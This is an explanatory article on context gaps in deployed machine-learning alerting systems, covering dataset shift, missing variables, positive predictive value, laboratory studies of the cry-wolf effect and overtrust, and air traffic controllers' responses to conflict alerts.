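# Context gaps in deployed AI systems and their effect on operators' trust

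## What a deployed model does not know, and what an alert is worth

A context gap is information that matters to a decision when and where people use a machine-learning model, but that the model's training data and inputs don't record. Every deployed model has one. A hospital risk score takes in blood pressure and laboratory values, but not how the patient looks. A factory monitor takes in vibration, but not what the shift crew has planned for the day. Much of the time the gap has no consequences. It starts to matter when the model raises alerts, because an operator then has to decide, often quickly, whether to act. The operator is the nurse, air traffic controller, security analyst, technician or engineer who receives the output during live work.

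Context gaps cause some false alerts, which are alerts for events that are not present. Operators who get many false alerts may respond slowly or stop responding, even to true ones. Psychologists were already writing about this reaction in the 1980s, when alarms were much simpler than today's models.

### How a model comes to miss things

Most alerting models learn from a table of past cases. Each row holds some inputs, such as vibration, temperature and running hours, and an outcome, such as whether a bearing failed within a day. Training adjusts a function until it estimates the outcomes well from the inputs. Developers then usually freeze the function. In use, the function takes live inputs and returns a number, such as the probability of a fault, and software raises an alert when that number passes a threshold. Language models instead train by predicting the next piece of text across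 an enormous collection, and in use they also draw on whatever text a person or program has placed in the input. For both kinds of model, a fact that appears in neither the training data nor the live input cannot inform the output.

Developers check the function on rows they held back from training, but this check is less informative than it seems because those rows come from the same machines, months and staff as the rest. Gruber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that a random split of one dataset does not correspond to deployment, where the data may come from another source and another population.

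Suppose a factory installs a monitor of this sort to warn of bearing faults. The missing context can be an event that happened after the training data end, such as a change of lubricant last week that made the machines vibrate differently. (For a language model, the relevant date is the training cutoff, after which its training data contain little or nothing.) It can also be informal expert knowledge, which experienced staff use but have not recorded. For example, the crew know that the machines shake on days when the hall is washed down. Part of such knowledge is tacit, meaning that staff cannot fully put it into words even when asked. Or the missing context can be a local condition, as when the developers collected their data in heated halls and this hall has no heating. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US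 Air Force, gives the example of a model that will not be accurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from such weather.

The hardest part of this problem is the context that people find so obvious that nobody states it. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, calls this the "background of obviousness", a phrase borrowed from philosophers. A plant can give its monitor some context by feeding in the cleaning schedule, so the column goes too far when it concludes that machines cannot read context at all. But staff record only what seems worth recording, which seldom includes what is obvious to them.

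*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that experts hold information a model lacks. It studied emergency department patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom hospitals have a standard risk score with nine inputs. Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members had identical values on all nine inputs. They found that, on average, doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients within a group tracked which of them suffered an adverse event. No function of the nine inputs could do the same, since a function returns one answer for identical inputs. The data are less firm than this argument, because most groups held only a handful of patients, and Alur and colleagues call the result suggestive. The doctors may also have used other entries in the chart as well as what they saw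 at the bedside.

The doctors could have had information the score lacked even if their predictions had been less accurate. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) constructs a case in which an expert sees both the recorded input and a second variable, while the algorithm sees only the recorded input. The expert predicts worse overall but still has information that no algorithm could extract from the record. Hospitals and firms often frame the choice between staff and a model as a contest of accuracy, but the result does not settle whether a context gap exists.

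### When the data change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. Statisticians classify it by which part of the probability distribution changes.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the relation of outcome to input, P(Y | X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the event becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but events and non-events each look as they did before. In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same reading means something different. After the lubricant change, a vibration level that used to indicate a worn bearing may be normal for a healthy machine.

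The distinction matters because the two changes need different repairs. If only the base rate has changed and the new rate is known, Bayes' theorem can correct the model's probabilities without retraining, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. According to the same paper, a changed relation is generally hard to adapt to because the way it changed is unknown. The plant must wait until it has collected enough new cases with known outcomes.

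Hospital staff can notice a new scanner, but they would have trouble noticing a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, therefore sorts shifts by whether they come from changes in technology, population and setting, or behaviour. For example, a hospital may adopt a new edition of the diagnostic codes, so that the old definitions no longer match; an urban hospital may take over rural practices; or a celebrity's diagnosis may make the news and lead people with few or no symptoms to come in for tests. In the letter's most drastic case, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

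*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports an experiment on how much accuracy a model can lose through the passage of time alone. Holzinger and Colletti trained image models to tell male from female in American high-school portraits from 1905 onwards, cut the training data off at successive years, and tested each model on later ones. The two models that did best on the training period, both convolutional networks, scored about 93% there and about 79% on later years. The simplest network lost only 7 points, but it started at about 69%. A high score at release therefore did not indicate how well a model would keep its accuracy. A century of portraits is very different from the data in a control room, and the size of the drop will not carry over to other tasks.

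Holzinger and Colletti also note that the forms of shift rarely occur alone. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *When Shift Happens*, which is that an unobserved variable may influence both the inputs and the outcome. When that variable changes from one site to another, the recorded data can show shifts in the inputs, the base rate and the relation between input and outcome all at once, even though only that variable has changed.

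### A fact nobody recorded

A missing fact can cause errors even when nothing has shifted. In the factory, the crew have washed down the hall on certain days both during the training period and since, so the data are stable. But the monitor cannot distinguish a cleaning day from an ordinary one, because no column in the table records cleaning.

Gruber and colleagues write the unrecorded context as Z and show what the model is then left with. For a fault monitor their result takes this form, where x is the reading and z runs over the possible values of the missing fact:

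P(fault | x) = sum over z of P(fault | x, z) × P(z | x)

A strong vibration may be harmless on a cleaning day but a sign of trouble on an ordinary one. The best possible estimate from the reading alone is an average of the two answers, weighted by how often each kind of day produces that reading. Ten times as much training data would make the model's estimate of this average more precise but would not change the average itself. Gruber and colleagues also split the scatter of outcomes at a given reading into two parts, neither of which shrinks with more data: the scatter that would remain if the model had the missing variable z, and the average squared distance between the weighted average and the right answer for each z.

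*JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes two standard kinds of uncertainty by what reduces them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too few cases, and more cases reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter left over at given inputs, and measuring more features per case reduces it on average, though a model with more inputs may need more cases to learn from. In a particular case, added context sometimes makes the model less certain by removing confidence it should not have had. In one of the paper's examples, a property's recorded features put the chance of a sale near zero, and the added fact that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance towards one half.

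Adding a missing variable can also be the cheaper fix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) examines an employment model that was deliberately trained without educational attainment in West Virginia, then applied in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Performance fell, and the researchers' method traced much of the loss to a change in how the inputs related to employment. They argue that adding education to the existing data can often cost less than gathering enough data from Maryland to fit a new model. If nobody can record the missing fact, a proxy may be enough. Reddy and colleagues show that variables carrying information about a hidden cause improve predictions at new sites. The factory's water meter reading would be such a variable, because it jumps when the crew get out the hoses.

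The model will not signal that the column is missing. The National Academies chapter warns that AI models cannot robustly detect data unlike their training data because "they do not know what they do not know." Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would not help with an unrecorded fact, because the inputs are not unusual. For example, a strong vibration on a cleaning day looks like any other strong vibration.

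A context gap is easy to confuse with a language model's context window, a deliberate attack, or an accident such as fog on a sensor. The context window is the amount of text the model can process at once. A larger window leaves room for more documents, and retrieval can fill that room by fetching documents or records at the time of use and adding them to the input, but neither supplies a fact that no document contains. In a deliberate attack, somebody causes the error on purpose, for instance by tampering with training data or by altering a road sign so that a classifier misreads it. The National Academies chapter calls both attacks and accidents "AI corruption", but the defences against them have little in common, since locking down a network does not protect a sensor from fog.

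Random error is the hardest kind to distinguish from error caused by missing context. Sensors are noisy, and some bearings fail with no warning that an instrument could detect. The practical test is whether some available fact would have changed the answer. Gruber and colleagues observe that what counts as chance depends on which variables one considers. The effects of a cleaning day, for example, look random when the monitor has no data about cleaning.

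### How many alerts are true

Two rates describe how well an alerting system separates events from non-events. The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events that do. Operators see neither rate directly. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) emphasises that their experience is closer to the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true.

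The PPV also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system checks. Out of N cases, base rate × N are events, and the system catches the hit rate's share of them. The remaining (1 − base rate) × N are non-events, and the system raises false alerts on the false alarm rate's share of those. Dividing true alerts by all alerts cancels N:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

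In an invented example, the factory's monitor covers 10,000 machine-days, with faults on 100 of them (1%) and none on the other 9,900. A hit rate of 80% gives 80 true alerts, and a false alarm rate of just 5% gives 495 false ones. The PPV is therefore 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

If the same monitor is moved to a plant with half as many faults, it finds 40 faults and raises nearly 500 false alerts, and the PPV drops to 7%. Bayes' theorem can correct the displayed probability for the new base rate, but 13 out of 14 alerts will still send the technician to a healthy machine unless someone also raises the threshold, which would make the monitor miss more faults. If the monitor instead stays at the original plant and a change of lubricant doubles its false alarm rate to 10%, the PPV also drops to about 7%. The first problem calls for a corrected base rate and the second for new training data,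 but the PPV alone does not show which has occurred. The number of alerts does, because it falls slightly from 575 to about 538 at the plant with fewer faults and nearly doubles to 1,070 after the change of lubricant.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Alerts per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 80 | 495 | 14% | 7.2 |
| Plant with half the faults | 40 | about 498 | 7% | 13.4 |
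| Original plant, new lubricant | 80 | 990 | 7% | 13.4 |
| Original plant, with the crew's cleaning log | 80 | 195 | 29% | 3.4 |

The last row covers a case in which 300 of the original 495 false alerts fall on cleaning days, and the crew keep a log of those days that the monitor never receives. Anyone who checks the log can set those 300 aside, which doubles the PPV to 29%. An alert therefore means a 0% chance of a fault on cleaning days and a 29% chance on other days. The model can't tell these days apart, so it can only give 14% for both, which is correct as an average over the year but too high on cleaning days and too low on other days.

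The gain from the log depends on no true alert falling on a cleaning day. If 8 of the 80 true alerts did, and the crew dismissed those too, the PPV would still look good at 27%, but the share of faults that lead to a repair would fall from 80% to 72%. Any rule that discards alerts therefore needs a check for true alerts among them.

The context gap causes only some of the false alerts. Most alerts were false before the monitor moved and before the lubricant changed, and most (195 of 275) are still false after the log supplies the missing fact. This is because the event is rare. With a 1% base rate and an 80% hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half the alerts to be true. Manzey and colleagues point out that an alarm system with a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate can still have a very low PPV when the event is rare.

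This also means that a vendor's PPV does not carry over to other sites. The remedy is local validation, which means measuring the model's performance on data from the site that will use it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals do this by first running the model without showing its output to clinicians.

An unwanted alert can be false or merely a nuisance, depending on what the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose a monitor sends an alert because a machine was hosed down. The alert is false if the monitor is meant to detect bearing faults. If it is meant only to detect vibration above a set limit, the alert is correct but needs no action, which makes it a nuisance alert. The technician makes the same trip either way, but retraining the monitor to be more accurate would remove only the false alerts.

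### Trust, and what operators do

Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation, which is distinct from what the operator does. A technician may distrust the monitor but still inspect every machine it flags because the plant's rules require it, or trust the monitor but skip an alert because two other machines are already down.

Manzey and colleagues describe operators' behaviour with two terms from the psychologist Joachim Meyer: compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance, which is refraining from action when it is silent. In theory, compliance depends on the PPV (the share of alerts that are true), and reliance depends on the share of silences that are correct. In the factory, only 14% of alerts are true, but silence is correct 99.8% of the time, since just 20 of the 9,425 machine-days without an alert had a fault. A lower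 base rate of faults widens this gap because it makes alerts less believable and silence more so.

After repeated false alerts, people respond more slowly to later alerts, or not at all, even when those alerts are true. This is called the cry-wolf effect, and many experiments have produced it. Ignoring alerts can be reasonable. Suppose an inspection takes an hour and an ignored fault loses c hours of production. Inspecting is worthwhile when PPV × c is greater than 1, so c must exceed about 7 hours at the original plant and about 13 after the lubricant change. If a fault typically loses 10 hours, a technician would be right to answer alerts before the change but not after it. But ignoring every alert also means missing the 80 true ones. The technician therefore needs a cross-check, which means comparing the alert with other information, such as the cleaning log, before deciding how to respond.

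Overtrust, the opposite error, is trusting a system more than its performance at that site warrants. An operator who overtrusts complies with false alerts that a glance at the machine would have exposed, or relies on the absence of alerts while a fault develops. Finlayson and colleagues cite mammography, where radiologists who relied too heavily on computer-aided detection became less able to detect disease themselves.

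Context gaps can lead to overtrust as easily as distrust, and less visibly. Suppose the change of lubricant had dampened the vibration of worn bearings instead of making healthy ones shake, and the hit rate had fallen from 80% to 40%. The monitor would raise 535 alerts instead of 575, a difference nobody on the floor is likely to notice. When it raised no alert, there would still be no fault more than 99% of the time. But it would miss 60 faults instead of 20, with no additional false alerts to prompt complaints.

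## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

Psychologists have studied the cry-wolf effect mostly in the laboratory, where they can set the share of true alarms (the PPV) exactly. In a typical experiment, students work on a demanding task while an imperfect alarm interrupts them, and the researchers record whether and how fast they respond. Students generally respond to a smaller share of alarms when a smaller share are true. How many they ignore depends heavily on whether they can check an alarm before acting on it and on how much else they have to do.

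### Early findings

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all alarms or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the doctoral thesis behind this article, Bliss (1993) also found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly changed response rates.

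Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. A person who matches that rate by answering a random 30% of alarms is right only 58% of the time, because most of the answered alarms are false and most of the true ones go unanswered.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues measured how fast people responded to warnings, paying them both for quick responses and for accuracy on a tracking task. Responses were fast when the warnings' positive predictive value (PPV) was high and mostly slow when it was low. In between, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were still fast at a PPV of 0.39, but most were slow at 0.25, the lowest value tested.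 Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the payoffs offered.

Joachim Meyer proposed the distinction between compliance and reliance in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment on how people respond to warnings. Participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment.

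### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues tested these ideas over a wider range of PPVs in four experiments with 256 participants. Students ran a simulated chemical plant. In one part of the screen, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals. In another, containers of finished product passed a control station at about six a minute, and an alarm system signalled each one as good with a green light or bad with a red light. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order of chemicals earned 1.5. Part of the students' pay depended on their points.

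The alarm had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4 in every group. Manzey and colleagues varied only the share of bad containers between groups, from 5% to 81%, which raised the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) from 0.1 to 0.9. The students learned how good their alarm was by practising on 100 containers with feedback and then seeing a table of its true hits, misses and false alarms.

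In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, they answered about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and almost all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. Individual students responded very differently at the low PPVs, although the averages there looked like probability matching. Of the 35 students with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered only some tended to answer more than matching would predict, for example 66% of alarms at a PPV of 0.5. Of the 21 students with a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9, 16 answered nearly every alarm.

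So 35 of the 56 students went to one extreme or the other, compared with about 10% in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. In a later review, cited by Manzey and colleagues, Bliss suggests that such differences depend partly on whether participants can check the alarms. At medium to high PPVs, 0% to 12% of participants went to extremes in studies where they could check alarms, compared with up to 52% where they could not.

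Ignoring so many alarms was the best available choice in this experiment. At a PPV of 0.1, a student who ignored every alarm was right nine times in ten, and no information on the screen could have helped the student do better. Ignoring alarms also freed time, and the groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less placed more orders than the others.

As with the factory technician, though, the answer depends on how harmful a miss is. If a miss is k times as harmful as a needless response, answering an alarm is worthwhile whenever the PPV is above 1/(1 + k). The experiment penalized both errors equally, so the threshold was 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, as it easily could be in a real chemical plant, the threshold falls to 0.01. A falling response rate can therefore be good calibration in one workplace and a serious hazard in another with the same PPV.

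Manzey and colleagues conclude from this that where misses are dangerous and nobody can check the alarm, employers should require a response to every alarm rather than let the operator decide. Airlines usually do this with the cockpit's traffic alert and collision avoidance system. Where more than half of alarms are true, Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response, since people answer nearly all of those alarms anyway.

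### What a cross-check changes

In the first experiment, unlike in most real workplaces, true and false alarms looked identical and came in random order. A factory operator can usually go and look, or consult the cleaning log. In the second experiment, 80 students could also check an alarm by opening a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

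The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. At PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, students checked nearly all alarms, although most checks showed that the alarm was false. Only two students in these groups ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block, and none ignored 90%. Students responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3.

Checking reduced the number of orders students placed. Those with PPVs of 0.5 or less placed about 61 per block, against about 75 in the first experiment, a loss worth some 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1, about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm. A student who ignored these alarms could be right about 90% of those containers, and raising that to 98% is worth only about 13 points. The comparison is rough, because the loss is an average over three groups and the gain is for only one, but it suggests that the most diligent students lost money by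 checking. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", though the same behaviour would be worthwhile in a plant where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

At a PPV of 0.9, acting without a check carries a 10% risk of a needless response, and at 0.1, ignoring the alarm carries a 10% risk of a miss. The points made these risks equal, yet students often took the first risk and almost never the second. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses feel worse, or that people generally forgive a mistake made by following an alarm more easily than one made by ignoring it.

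In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect two readings instead of one, so a check took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often at every PPV, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to exchange the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. At a PPV of 0.1, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they mostly complied without checking. Checking was still the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

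| Experiment | Students | Response at PPV 0.1 | Response at PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-check | 56 | Ignored about 84% of alarms | Answered almost all |
| Cross-check of about 8 seconds | 80 | Checked almost all | Answered most directly, checked others |
| Cross-check of about 14 seconds | 60 | Checked most | Half the group answered at least 90% directly |
| Cross-check, plus a third task | 60 | Ignored most | Answered most directly |

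These results bear on context gaps because a cross-check gives an operator information that the alarm lacks. They suggest that people do not give up on an alarm just because its PPV is low, as long as they have a quick check and time to use it. However, the laboratory check settled every case, whereas a glance at a log or a patient's chart often leaves doubt. Manzey and colleagues say it is still unknown how much uncertainty a check must remove to have this effect.

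### Do false alarms also spoil the silence?

In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance without affecting reliance, but people do not always behave this way. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that led to a much-cited 2007 article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 undergraduates track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures, and one had an alarm that caught all 40 but also raised 32 false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

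With the false-alarm-prone system, students took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect system. They were even slower than students with no alarm, who noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. Their tracking also suffered while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge when they had no reason to. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses.

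Eye-tracking data show a similar effect. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone with alarms of different quality. When the pilots were busy, those with a false-alarm-prone system took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with a perfect alarm. They caught 42% of failures during busy periods, while pilots without any alarm caught 92%. They also spent about 11% of quieter periods looking at the gauges, twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm. The detection percentages are imprecise because each pilot met only ten failures, but the delay after an alert is large.

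One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to remove this difference by showing 60 students a red or green cue on every aided trial and telling them afterwards whether they had been right. Lowering the share of correct green cues did not affect compliance. But when 75% of the red cues were correct instead of 95%, the students stopped relying on the green cues altogether, even though 90% of those were correct. Both kinds of error were equally visible, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation.

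Manzey and colleagues did not find this effect. In their second experiment, at a PPV of 0.1, students checked practically no green lights, although nine out of ten red ones were false. These green lights were correct 98% of the time. When this fell to 93%, students checked about 40% of them, so they were paying close attention to misses. The two sets of results may differ because a check in the simulated plant took eight seconds and several clicks, while the students watching a gauge needed only a glance, which a vague suspicion may be enough to prompt. Manzey and colleagues also note that they did not design their experiments to detect such cross-effects.

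Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared two alert thresholds for student pilots who watched for traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task. The lower threshold produced more false alerts and fewer misses. Pilots complied with alerts less, but their tracking improved, which is the opposite of what Dixon and colleagues observed. The results may differ because more of the alerts were true in the cockpit study. With the simple two-state alert, lowering the threshold raised false alerts from 10 to 16 and cut misses from 10 to 4, so the PPV fell only from 78% to 72%. The false-alarm-prone system in the gauge experiment had a PPV of 56%. Accepting a few more false alerts to reduce misses may be worthwhile while most alerts are still true.

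### False alarms that make sense

In nearly all these experiments the false alarms were arbitrary. When a context gap causes an error, though, the operator can often see what set off the alert. For example, a technician who knows the crew has just hosed down the hall will understand why the vibration monitor went off.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this difference in a driving simulator. One version of a collision warning went off at random, with no threat the driver could identify. Another went off in situations that its algorithm classed as hazardous but the driver did not. The random warnings lowered trust and compliance, while the context of the understandable ones encouraged drivers to trust and follow later warnings.

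This result is the most relevant to context gaps, and it is encouraging because it suggests that operators can forgive an unneeded alert if they see the reason for it. But the understandable warnings were nuisance alerts rather than false ones. A driver may take such a warning as a sign that the system is working, but it is less clear that a technician would feel the same about the fortieth alert on a cleaning day. One driving study is also not enough to establish how long this tolerance lasts.

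Lees and Lee are also unusual in reporting trust as well as behaviour. Most of the evidence that false alerts "erode trust" comes from studies that did not measure trust. Manzey and colleagues counted responses and checks. Dixon and colleagues write of effects on "operator trust", but they measured response times, detection rates and tracking errors. Wickens and colleagues inferred distrust from where pilots looked, and Wiczorek and colleagues calculated what they call two types of trust from the students' decisions.

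A student who ignores an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 may simply have calculated that 90% of its alarms are false. If so, people should start responding again as soon as they learn that the PPV has improved. If the alarm has instead left a general dislike or suspicion, better accuracy may not be enough. Experiments that record only behaviour at a fixed PPV cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is better evidence of general distrust when people stop relying on the alarm's silence, because a low PPV gives them no reason to do so, but experimental results differ on how often this happens.

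### When alarms are usually right

A high PPV also causes a problem, because people stop checking the alarms. In the second chemical plant experiment, students with a PPV of 0.9 complied with most alarms without checking, and they responded correctly to 87% of them. Students with a PPV of 0.1 responded correctly to 98%, because they did check. Under the experiment's payoffs, skipping the check was a reasonable way to save time and not yet overtrust.

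Overtrust is easier to recognise when people stop taking their own precautions. In *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, Maltz and Shinar put 43 people in a driving simulator with a warning system and a distracting second task. The less reliable system helped, because distracted drivers responded to its alarms by leaving more room behind the car in front. When the system was more reliable, drivers relied on it too much.

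Unlike a red light, an AI aid can include an explanation with its alert. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment on alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants all had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper does not describe them as drone operators, and they reviewed the alerts after the event. Each person judged 20 alerts, 14 that the system had classified correctly and six that it had classified wrongly. One group saw only the system's verdict. A second could consult a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had led to the verdict, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same evidence.

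| Group | Agreement with the system | Correct decisions | Self-reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 74% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Language model | 89% | 71% | 0.11 |

The self-reliance score is high when people who were right at first keep their judgement despite a wrong verdict from the system. Both kinds of explanation lowered this score, though they also improved decisions overall. The people who questioned the language model did about as well as if they had accepted every verdict, which would have made them right 70% of the time. The explanations made people agree with the system more, but did little to help them find its mistakes.

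Scores varied widely within each group of about 19 people, so the difference between the dashboard and the language model could be due to chance. The drop from 0.57 to 0.11 is harder to attribute to chance. Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants about trust, and the average ratings were almost identical, at 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the language model. These ratings alone gave no sign that one group might be giving up correct judgements more readily than the other.

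This result is worrying for systems with context gaps. An explanation can only present evidence that the system has. If the decisive fact is missing from the data, a fluent explanation of the rest may persuade the operator to disregard the knowledge that would have exposed the error.

### From students to professionals

Almost all of these participants were students, some of them student pilots, and none of the experiments compares students with experienced operators. The percentages probably do not apply to experienced operators, but the direction of the main effect probably does, since anyone who has to divide their time has reason to give less of it to alarms that are rarely true.

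The laboratory differed from real workplaces in ways that could have raised or lowered response rates. Students lost two points for a miss in the chemical plant, whereas professionals who could lose a patient or an aircraft have much more reason to answer a doubtful alarm. But answering took the students only one click. Fewer might have complied directly if it had taken an hour's inspection, and Manzey and colleagues say their results may overstate direct compliance at high PPVs for this reason. The students also knew their alarm's PPV from the start, and those with the worst alarm saw two or three alarms a minute. A technician who gets a few alerts a week has to estimate the PPV from memory, and may never learn which of the ignored alerts were true.

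How a task is described can change how people respond to an unreliable alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students search blurred pictures for a digit with an imperfect aid. Some students were told that the task represented cancer screening, and others that it represented sorting two types of tissue, but both versions used the same points. Among students whose aid was prone to false alarms, those given the cancer description re-checked the most pictures of any group in the experiment, and those given the tissue description re-checked the fewest. The colours and labels of the cues also differed between the two versions, so the description may not explain the whole difference. Still, if a few sentences of instruction can change students' responses this much, response rates from a simulated plant are a weak guide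 to those in a control room where the consequences are real.

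## Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic control computers use fixed rules, not a trained model, to raise conflict alerts. They project each aircraft's path forward from radar data and alert the controller if two paths come too close. They lack facts that controllers know, much as a trained model would. Researchers have recorded how controllers respond to these alerts during live work. Such field data are rare, and they do not show the cry-wolf effect that the laboratory results might suggest.

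### How the projection works

A conflict alert warns of a loss of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the logic shared by the many versions of the program. Designers choose a minimum distance and a look-ahead time long enough for the controller to notice the alert, decide what to do and radio the pilot, and for the aircraft to turn or climb. The program projects the paths of both aircraft over that time and raises an alert if the distance between them at any projected moment is at or below the minimum. A minimum safe altitude warning works the same way, with the ground or a mast in place of the second aircraft.

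In an invented example, two airliners fly towards each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, so the distance between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute. If the alert is set to start 75 seconds before they come within the minimum distance of 5 miles, it starts when they are 25 miles apart. But the controller has already told one pilot to begin descending at a point the aircraft will reach 20 seconds later. Descending at 1,500 feet a minute, that aircraft will be 1,000 feet below the other a minute after the alert starts, which is enough separation and leaves 15 seconds to spare. The alert then stops, although nobody has responded to it.

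A conflict alert can sound after the controller has already given an instruction to resolve the conflict, because the program has the radar track but not the instruction. En-route systems, which cover flights between airports, hold some routes and temporary altitudes, but controllers near airports seldom type in the turns and landing clearances they give by radio. The program also cannot detect when a pilot who can see the other aircraft has agreed to stay clear of it. A shorter look-ahead would prevent some of these alerts but leave less time to act when the conflict is real.

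Controllers could close much of this gap by entering every instruction they give. Allendoerfer and colleagues advise against it, because controllers have the least time to type when traffic is heaviest, which is also when they most need the alerts. The researchers would rather have the program use the instructions that controllers send to the cockpit as data and the information that aircraft broadcast about their own turns.

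### How many alerts needed no action

To find out what controllers do when an alert starts, Allendoerfer and colleagues collected alert data from 22 US facilities. They requested voice recordings from each facility, mainly for the hours and sectors (blocks of airspace) with the most alerts. They listened to the five minutes before and after each alert for any message that addressed the problem, whether an instruction to turn or just an advisory about nearby traffic.

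En-route controllers responded to 87 of 231 conflict alerts and four of 46 altitude warnings. The FAA's database showed no operational error, such as a loss of separation, in any of these cases. Allendoerfer and colleagues reasoned that an alert with no response and no error had not been needed, so they classed 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the altitude warnings as nuisance alerts. Near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, give the same four percentages but call the alerts "unnecessary". "Unnecessary" is the better word here because the category includes false alerts, which warn of conflicts that would never have happened, as well as nuisance alerts.

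The 91% is a weak estimate. It rests on 46 warnings, 40 of them from two centres, Atlanta and Salt Lake City. About 85% of the aircraft involved were in a special category, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights that had agreed their movements with controllers beforehand. For en-route conflict alerts, the share was 52%. These flights are a clear example of a context gap, since the controller knew about the arrangement but the program had no information about it. But they also make the 91% poor evidence about ordinary airliners. The sample also came mostly from the hours with the most alerts, so none of the four percentages represents a typical hour.

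A missing response to an alert is also ambiguous. The controller may have looked at the two aircraft and decided they were safe, or may not have noticed the alert, and the absence of an error afterward does not establish which happened.

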